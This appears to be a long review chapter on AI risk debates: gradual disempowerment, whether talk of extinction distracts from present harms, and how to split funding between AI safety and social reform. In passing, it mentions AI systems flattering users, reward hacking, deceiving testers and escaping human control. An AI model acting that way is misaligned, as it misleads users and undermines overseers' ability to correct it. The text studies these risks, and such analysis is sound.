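| Income moving from workers to AI's owners | Profit motive | Private owners keep what they save on wages |
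| Skipping safety work to finish first | Any rivalry | The prize can be profit, military power or prestige |
| AI weapons and propaganda aimed abroad | Any rivalry | Governments want them for use against other governments |
| A government spying on its own citizens | Neither | Rulers may fear dissent even without a foreign or commercial rival |
| Chatbots that flatter their users | Neither | Users' ratings can reward flattery in a free public service too |
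| Reward hacking | Neither | Every developer has to train on something it can measure |
| Loss of control over a highly capable AI | Neither | A lone, patient developer could still misjudge what its system has learned |

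## Can gradual social harm become an existential catastrophe?

Christiano's scenario requires an AI that has learned to pursue the wrong thing. Some researchers think people could lose control of their future even if every AI did roughly what its users asked, through changes that would look like ordinary business and politics at the time.

The idea builds on *structural risk*, harm that comes from a technology changing people's incentives, without any malfunction or malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, illustrate it with the railways of 1914. Train timetables interlocked, so governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still argue about how much this mattered, but the trains worked as intended. AI might create similar pressure between nuclear powers.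 If it helps one country find another's hidden submarines, the second may fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

Incentives can also cause harm that looks like a technical fault. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian even though it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who might cut the project. Commentators blamed the car's vision software.

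Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would remain if one person had behaved better. If it would, the remedy has to change the incentives. The race between AI laboratories is a good example of such a danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model in which, once the market is large enough, firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

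Most structural harms are not permanent. Societies have broken up monopolies and passed privacy laws. To count as existential, a structural harm would also have to destroy people's ability to correct it.

### When institutions stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They assume that AI improves steadily, without a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated attempt by machines to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

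1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting, buying and protesting.
2. They also serve people because they need them as workers, consumers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. AI gradually becomes a better and cheaper replacement in these roles.
4. Companies and governments that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't.
5. As the need for people disappears, each system drifts away from their interests.
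6. The systems reinforce one another's drift until people can no longer reverse it.

The economic part of the argument starts with consumer spending, which makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP. Households pay for much of it out of wages, so companies can get rich by making what ordinary people want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GDP is 100 and consumers spend 70 of it. AI then halves consumer spending to 35, while all other spending rises from 30 to 100. GDP has grown by 35 per cent, but consumers' share of it has fallen to 26 per cent. Companies would have more reason to make chips and weapons and less reason to build houses, and anyone who watched only GDP would think the economy was doing well.

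Culture has also depended on people. An idea that ruined its believers used to stop spreading once they could no longer work and promote it. If AI produces most books, videos and conversation, such an idea could keep spreading without their help. AI is already very persuasive in conversation, though most of that effect fades.

Governments depend on taxpayers for money and on officials and soldiers to carry out orders, and any of these people can refuse. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI for administration and policing could ignore its citizens and still function.

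People normally use one of these systems to correct another. For example, voters get the government to tax companies, and journalists expose government abuses. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all the systems could fail together. Companies would spend their profits on lobbying, governments would protect the companies that fund them, and AI-made culture would make it seem sensible to hand more decisions to AI.

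This could begin well before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people working with AI assistants will compete with people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If the assistants make their users more productive but distort their values, those users could outcompete people working alone. Important work would then drift away from what people value, even though a person was involved in all of it. Deferring to an assistant need not be harmful, since it may give good advice.

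### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about power and money. Like Butterick, Drago compares the future with states that depend on oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, he notes that these states often do worse than countries with more varied economies at raising ordinary people's living standards. Drago and Laine (2025) extend the comparison to companies in a longer series with the same title, arguing that anyone who earns money from AI instead of from people's work has less reason to invest in people.

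A resource can have this effect on a government without dominating the economy. By 1900, nitrate and iodine provided half of Chile's public revenue but only 14 per cent of its GDP. So a government might depend on AI companies for revenue while most people still have jobs.

The evidence for the resource curse is mixed, though, as Norway's success with oil suggests. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that rising resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy in about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies.

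If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the money. Private companies own most of the AI industry, so for now the comparison with oil states fits those companies better than governments. One popular remedy, a heavy tax on AI to support people without jobs, would make a government more like an oil state, because its revenue would no longer depend on its citizens' work. The tax might still be worth having, but it would be safer in a country that already had strong courts and elections.

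Oil states are also better evidence that people could lose political power than that they could become poor. Qatar's citizens have little say over their government but live very comfortably. But even a rich oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so AI could make rulers less dependent on their people than oil ever has. None of these cases can show that the loss of power would be permanent.

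### Many small disruptions

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a more violent route, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk *accumulative*, to distinguish it from a *decisive* risk, where the catastrophe would come from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

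Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake recordings have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. People don't trust official information, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

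Societies recover from most disasters, and many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread across the world, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies recovered within a few years. Europe also recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people. Kasirzadeh plausibly explains how AI could make a disaster worse, but says much less about why nobody could rebuild afterwards.

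### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios contain only feedback that makes the harm grow, whereas people would notice what was happening to them and many would resist.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AI directly removes $a$ points of people's influence over society, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each point lost then leads to a further loss of $b$ points. The total loss is

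$$a + ab + ab^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-b},$$

provided that $b$ lies between −1 and 1. If people respond to a loss by winning some influence back, $b$ is negative. With a direct loss of 10 points, the totals are:

| Further loss per point lost, $b$ | Total loss of influence |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (strong resistance) | 6.7 |
| 0 (no feedback) | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |

The same direct effect can cause a modest setback or a complete loss of influence, depending on the feedback. Nobody has measured $b$ for a real society, so neither pessimists nor their critics can settle the question by listing feedback loops.

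Jedlička's historical examples suggest that $b$ may also change over time. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s, but neither revolt had much lasting effect. American screenwriters had more success in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on the use of AI. The strike cost the studios money because they still needed writers. Employers would lose nothing from a strike by workers they didn't need. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed before AI has replaced most workers, which is also when the danger is hardest to prove.

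Jedlička thinks professionals threatened by AI may organise better than earlier workers did. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, protects workers more than the United States does, so a loss of influence in one region need not spread to the others. But he thinks resistance might not be peaceful. People whose livelihoods depend on AI might form a bloc against those it has impoverished, and the conflict between them could be a disaster.

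### Would aligned AI prevent it?

The most detailed published criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, in which the researcher Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the story either involve misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He considers both serious dangers, but doubts that all humans would lose power if AI were aligned.

On the economy, he points out that if machines do all the work, the income goes to their human owners. Even if AIs could earn wages, making more copies of them would push those wages down, and governments could tax whatever was left. As for culture, people with money would still choose what to read and watch. Others would see that the people AI had harmed were doing badly, and would copy those who were flourishing.

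He finds it hardest to see how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose power. They could ask truthful, highly capable advisers where their decisions were leading, and they would be few enough to make agreements with one another. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

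Defenders of the argument reply that someone can legally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money. The example partly undermines their case, because British monarchs knew they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him in 1649, which looks more like an open takeover than a gradual loss of control.

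A better reply is that an AI can count as aligned whether it serves an institution or the person leading it. A government's AI that serves the institution may leave officials approving decisions they no longer make, while one that serves the president personally could help turn a republic into a dictatorship. Good advice may also fail when nobody can act on it alone. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades, but each still has a reason to let others bear the cost of cutting emissions.

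Much of the disagreement comes down to how much it costs to keep people in charge, and for how long. Imagine two equally rich companies. One lets AI decide everything and the other keeps people in control. If control costs the second company a fifth of its wealth once, and the companies grow equally fast afterwards, it keeps 44 per cent of their combined wealth indefinitely. But suppose waiting for human decisions reduces its growth from 10 to 8 per cent every year:

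| Years | Share of the company that keeps people in control |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 29% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 2.5% |

Davidson's side expects that keeping people in charge would put a company at only a small disadvantage. An aligned AI could compete just as hard for its owner and consult the owner only about how to use the proceeds. The other side expects people to slow every important decision, and doubts that owners who rarely intervene would stay in control. Regulation could help the slower company by requiring its competitor to keep people in charge too, but only if it also bound their foreign rivals.

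Davidson also tries to make the strongest case for the argument he rejects. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several competing blocs, selling systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People who hand over more to AI get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. A minority keeps asking for the truth, but its share of the world's wealth shrinks. This scenario seems more plausible than one where nobody thinks to ask for advice, since people already like chatbots that flatter them.

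His other objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, perhaps with help from better AI, so he would leave most of the work until later. That is reasonable if people's ability to respond grows faster than the problem, but much less so if it depends on strikes, taxes and votes that lose their force as AI replaces people.

### When a loss becomes permanent

A society can be unjust, or rely on AI for nearly everything, without having suffered an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment existential only if humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and has no realistic way of getting it back. Handing decisions to AI does not meet this standard if people can still overrule or replace it.

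This standard also shows a limit to Davidson's criticism. If a few hundred people kept all the power, nearly everyone alive would have lost control, even though humanity as a whole had not lost it to machines. Past dictatorships ended partly because dictators died, quarrelled with their allies or lost the support of their soldiers. A ruling group with AI soldiers and officials would have fewer of these weaknesses, so its rule might last much longer. Such a future could be one of the worst things AI causes, but whether it counts as existential depends on how long it would last and how badly the rulers would treat everyone else.

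### Where this leaves the dispute

Kasirzadeh rejects the common practice of treating social harms and existential risk as separate subjects. She wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social harms combine as to superintelligence. She recalls that in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said his worries were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, because hers were not as "existentially serious".

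The arguments for gradual disempowerment support an important part of her view. If they are right, monopoly, propaganda and unaccountable government could lead to an existential catastrophe, and researchers can't dismiss them as minor merely because each is survivable on its own. But not every present harm is a step towards catastrophe. An unfair grocery price, for example, matters to the shopper but doesn't threaten humanity's future.

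The arguments don't fully support the extension view either. Rulers and employers have always had reasons to neglect people they didn't need, but they have always needed many people. In Kulveit's argument and Drago and Laine's most serious predictions, these incentives become so dangerous only once AI can replace people in nearly every role. No earlier technology could do that, and employers have not yet replaced workers with AI on a mass scale. Kasirzadeh's scenario needs much less automation, but it gives less reason to think the damage would be permanent.

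One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that an AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape control, so job losses would be the lesser worry. This may be true of complete automation, but social damage could come earlier and make an escape more likely. For example, a government that depended on AI companies for half its revenue would find it very hard to order them to switch off a system they could no longer control.

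## Does concern about extinction distract from present harms?

Kasirzadeh wants researchers to study social harms and existential risk together. Many critics of the AI industry think talk of extinction makes this harder, because it draws attention, money and political effort away from people AI is already harming. This *distraction argument* is about the effects of discussing a danger, so it could be correct even if the danger is real.

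### The charge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied three days later that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would require developers to disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do.

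Gebru also thought that such talk hides who is responsible. She complained that people who describe AI as a super-powerful tool can blame the tool for what they build for profit (Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*).

In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Context the following month that such predictions overshadow harms researchers have documented for years, such as racial bias in facial recognition. She feared that the industry would have too much influence over new rules, and she put more hope in privacy law and organised labour.

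Later in June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes their claim that the idea of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms", because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editors also thought the idea encouraged an AI race between nations and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

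Critics still argue that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. Luccioni and LaCroix wrote in November 2026 that stories of catastrophe obscure conflicts over electricity, water and labour, and give industry insiders authority at the expense of democratic debate. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a milder version of the argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to concentrate on accountability.

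### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalize the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it has them, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. They find little support for any of the four effects.

| Claimed effect of talk about existential risk | Swoboda and colleagues' reply |
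|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | They already had power and money, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries used theirs to play risks down |
| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | Companies respond quickly to present faults that hurt their brands, and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using contracts to stop staff warning regulators |
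| Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI | In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk |

They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention to one danger of a technology can increase attention to its other dangers. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer who worries about bias may put effort into cleaning the training data, while one who worries about extinction may think this achieves little.

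One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Most of their replies also show only that something else could explain each effect, not that talk of extinction contributed nothing. Even if ChatGPT accounts for most of the new investment, excitement about all-powerful machines could have added some.

Their four effects leave out Gebru's complaint about responsibility, which does not depend on attention being limited. She is right that developers can sound like bystanders when they wonder aloud what AI might do to humanity. But the belief that AI could escape control doesn't excuse its makers, and if anything, people who believe this have more reason to hold the makers liable.

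### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

Critics describe two ways companies might benefit from concern about extinction, and these partly conflict. *Nature*'s editors thought that fear of a distant catastrophe would weaken regulation. Others think it will produce regulation that suits the biggest companies. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the US government should license developers. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the smaller company Stability AI, called licences "a kinda moat", according to The Conversation. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* argues that strict oversight would burden start-ups more than big companies, which already have compliance departments. The leaders of big companies might therefore benefit without having planned it.

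Fear of extinction could lead to weak rules in one area and burdensome ones in another. But critics need to specify which they expect, because otherwise almost any outcome would seem to confirm their criticism.

The leading AI companies' response to the California bill that Newsom vetoed is hard to reconcile with the idea that they spread fear in order to get regulated. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most start-ups, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI's president has since helped to fund Leading the Future's campaign against strict regulation. This record fits better with a weaker claim, that companies enjoy the publicity of having a fearsome product but resist the laws that such fear might lead to.

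Another argument is that the executives may not mean what they say. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if industry leaders really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should close their data centres and hand everything over to governments. But as the models of racing show, an executive who expects rivals to carry on could believe the warning and still not stop, though this may not justify continuing.

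Even a self-serving warning can be true. Price compares the dispute with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers warned that cold weather could make seals in the booster rockets fail, but officials who wanted to launch treated the warning with disdain, and seven people died the next day. Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and he suggests the slogan "big bang, low bar" for this rule.

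The comparison fits academics who warn about AI better than it fits executives, because the engineers had nothing to gain from raising the alarm. Under Price's rule, people shouldn't dismiss the danger, but the rule doesn't determine how much of a legislature's time the danger deserves or how to divide money between causes.

### An experiment with headlines

The psychologist Elke Weber has suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry". If she is right, reading about extinction should leave people less worried about everything else. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

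The first experiment, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, recruited another 4,800 Americans. Each experiment randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, each in the form of five headlines with short introductions. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

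Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. A dash means the experiment did not use that measure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
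| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, though the evidence for this was weaker when Study 3 repeated the question on a ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

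The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the awkward result. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. Testing that many at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. Before this adjustment, the fall looked very unlikely to be chance. Afterwards, its P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 limit for significance.

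Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. It was larger than Study 2, which makes it the better guide, but it wasn't an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and its participants rated every statement about a type of risk, while those in Study 2 rated only one. Judging by Study 3's P value of 0.45, the true effect among its participants could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a large distraction effect on readers, but a small one remains possible.

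Ratings also don't measure the decisions that critics care about. A participant can rate every harm highly, but a committee that uses a morning to discuss extinction has less time for software that screens tenants. The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading five headlines, so they can't show how years of such coverage affect legislators, grant-makers, researchers and editors. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also treat the effects on news agendas, funding and regulation as open questions.

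### Laws, searches and grants

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, has since said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have benefited from each other's work even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

The main American AI policy of 2023 supports his argument. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later supports the critics somewhat better. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on the wider social harms.

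Evidence from online searches is mixed. In a simple statistical model of Google searches from January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing it omits affects both kinds of search, which can't be quite true. Several critics, including Whittaker and Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the alarm of spring 2023 than before it.

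Organisations that work on present harms did not lose their funding that year either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Grants take months to arrange, so these increases may partly reflect decisions made before the alarm.

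Newer evidence also shows growing attention to both catastrophic risks and present harms. In October 2025, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years to influence how AI affects areas such as democracy, education and work. That autumn Newsom signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed another requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. Earlier that year, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI.

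The clearest recent example in the critics' favor comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's new remit included ordinary crimes such as fraud, so concern about extinction did not simply replace concern about present harms, but the government did exclude some present harms from the institute's work.

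*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares research on bias in AI with research on whether robots could deserve rights. It reports similar numbers of publications but large differences in funding and policy influence, and does not conclude that one subject displaced the other. Interest in robot rights is also a poor proxy for concern about extinction, since a person can have either without the other.

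All this evidence has the same weakness. ChatGPT made every question about AI more prominent, so work on present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without the talk of extinction. A period when such talk faded might help separate its effect from ChatGPT's. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described one in March 2026, when people seemed to have "moved on" to using AI for work and birthday parties. If the critics are right, present harms should have received more attention during such a lull, after allowing for other news.

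### Can familiar harms hide new ones?

Conversely, some people who worry about extinction fear that fixing only today's algorithmic harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). For example, a developer could train a model to stop giving sexist answers without learning whether people could switch off a more capable version.

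Others want to discuss both extinction risk and present harms. Two AI researchers, Brauner and Chan (2023), write in the title of their article that "AI Poses Doomsday Risks" but that this "Doesn't Mean We Shouldn't Talk About Present Harms Too".

Familiar harms can also draw attention away from other present harms. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies and academics overlook the risk that people will lose skills or become addicted to AI. Companies prioritise harms covered by existing laws, such as discrimination and hate speech, because they have to obey those laws. They also favour work that serves their economic interests, and some threats are easier to identify than others. A biased loan decision, for example, leaves a record that someone can check, unlike a slow loss of the ability to write or concentrate. The paper leaves the importance of each factor for future research to establish.

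The same reasoning applies to loss of control, which nobody has experienced and few laws mention. So there are good reasons to expect institutions to neglect unfamiliar dangers, though this doesn't show that any particular danger is real.

Bristow and colleagues think much of the quarrel comes from disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control. People who consider the chance negligible will see time spent on the risk as wasted, while those who consider it high will think the world spends far too little time on it, even if every grant for work on bias continues. Better data on searches and grants would not change either side's estimate of that chance.

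### Messages that mobilise people

Some campaigners who accept the risk of extinction have concluded that they should talk about it less. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aims to build public demand for rules that reduce AI's risks, including catastrophic ones. In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

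In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. This method forces people to choose, unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings. Messages about jobs came first on average, and messages about children did nearly as well and more consistently. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

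The test is a limited guide to political action. Nobody in it signed a petition or wrote to a politician, and in focus groups people who worried about their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can make a whole theme look weak. For example, a single line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the score for mental health. The three messages about existential risk may not have been the best possible ones.

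Still, the result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms. If Americans find extinction the least compelling of six reasons to act on AI, it is unlikely to be distracting them from the other five. Lawmakers and wealthy donors may respond differently.

The ranking measures what moves people, which is a poor guide to what is true or important. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a news story about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are. They still recommend vivid stories of present harm, even when the harm is rare. Campaigners who follow this advice risk misleading the public about the size of a problem, even if every story they tell is accurate.

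They may also win the wrong laws. People who support a campaign because they fear for their children will probably want rules about children. A law that keeps young people away from companion chatbots could be well worth having, but it would not stop a highly capable model from deceiving its testers.

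## Should the next dollar go to AI safety or to social reform?

Nobody can spend the same grant twice, whatever talk of extinction does to people's attention. A donor with $100 million may have to choose between research on controlling advanced AI and a campaign for stronger privacy or labour law. The choice depends on what another $100 million would achieve in each area, given what everyone else already spends, so the donor doesn't need to know which problem is worse.

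The usual way to compare causes comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. It multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{proportional rise in spending}} \times \frac{\text{proportional rise in spending}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

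Effective altruists compare causes by *scale*, *tractability* and *neglectedness*. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, tractability is how much of it a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little is currently spent on it. An extra $1 million doubles the effort on a cause that gets $1 million a year, but adds only 0.1% to the effort on one that gets $1 billion. Spending the next dollar on an enormous problem can therefore do little good, either because the problem already gets plenty of money or because money doesn't help solve it.

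### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that $100 million of safety work cuts the risk of human extinction by a thousandth of its size, for instance from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, the expected saving is

$$0.10 \times 0.001 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 800{,}000 \text{ lives}.$$

If the initial risk is only 0.1 per cent, the same work saves 8,000 expected lives. If a social reform would save 20,000 lives for the same money, safety work saves more expected lives than reform when the initial risk is above 0.25 per cent, and fewer when it is below.

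The result depends just as heavily on the assumption that safety work cuts the risk by a thousandth. The table shows the expected lives saved if safety work is less effective.

| Risk of extinction | Cut by a thousandth | Cut by a ten-thousandth | Cut by a hundred-thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 3% | 240,000 | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 800 | 80 |

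If safety work is a hundred times less effective than first assumed, social reform is the better use of the money even at a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and safety work is better only if the risk is above 25 per cent. People argue much more about the probability of extinction than about how far a given grant would reduce it, although an error in either has the same effect on the answer.

The example also makes reform look easier to measure than it is. A privacy law or a rule against price-fixing mostly protects people's liberty or income, so comparing its benefits with lives saved requires deciding how much liberty or income is worth one life.

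### What each cause already gets

Nobody has a complete total for either cause. For AI safety, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, estimates what 13 philanthropic funders give. For social reform, the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the areas that ten American foundations have promised to support, and the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* gives that agency's budget.

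| Source | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | about $570 million | 2025 | Philanthropic grants for AI safety |
| Manifund | about $1.85 billion | 2026, expected | Philanthropic grants for AI safety |
| MacArthur Foundation | $500 million | Five years from October 2025 | Promised grants on AI and democracy, education, culture, work and security |
| FTC | $383.6 million | Fiscal year 2026 | The agency's whole budget, for all industries |

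The AI safety totals are sums of Manifund's estimates for each funder. They count some money twice, where one funder gives through another, and leave out what governments and AI companies spend on safety themselves. More than half of the 2026 total comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving, whose $1 billion is for catastrophic risks and may not all go to AI. Some of the rest is still only planned. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the total, but by 1 November it had not published a list of its "AI resilience" grants.

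Even so, philanthropists expect to give AI safety nearly five times the FTC's budget this year, so it is no longer a tiny cause. But that is only about 0.25% of the $700 billion that companies will invest in AI in 2026, according to the estimate Butterick cites. Social reform gets far more than the table shows, because unions, political parties, courts and regulators all over the world work on it.

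Recent changes in funding are easier to compare than the totals. Grants for AI safety have roughly tripled in a year, while some work on digital rights and free media has lost its main supporter. ARTICLE 19's *Targeted* identified at least 283 projects on free expression, worth at least $1.7 billion, that lost American aid in the 2025 cuts. Those projects may have run for several years, so this is not an annual figure. A former US official says in The Guardian's *US funding for global internet freedom effectively gutted* (2026) that one programme made no grants "this year". European foundations have not put much into the field either. In Philea's *Journalism and Media Funding in Europe* (2026), 36 funders gave journalism and media 3.2 per cent of their budgets. On neglectedness alone, the case for giving the next dollar to reform has become stronger.

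Suppose the risk of extinction is 3 per cent, the first $100 million grant to AI safety cuts that risk by a thousandth, and each further grant of the same size does half as much as the one before. Five safety grants would then save an expected 240,000, 120,000, 60,000, 30,000 and 15,000 lives respectively. The first four grants should go to safety and the fifth to the reform that saves 20,000 lives, even though extinction is still by far the bigger problem.

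A donor can't tell from a cause's average results where it is on such a curve. The FTC estimates that its antitrust work saved consumers $3.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, or about $17 for every dollar of its competition budget. But hiring one more lawyer might save consumers much more than that per dollar, or almost nothing.

Rejected applications are a little more informative. In July 2026 a new fund, grantmaking.ai, distributed $1 million for AI safety. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the money covered only 33 projects. Digital Freedom Fund's *DFF funds 16 new legal actions for digital rights* (2026) reports 86 applications and 17 grantees in the fund's latest round. So both causes have small projects waiting for money, though these figures don't measure how much good those projects would do.

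### What experts fear most

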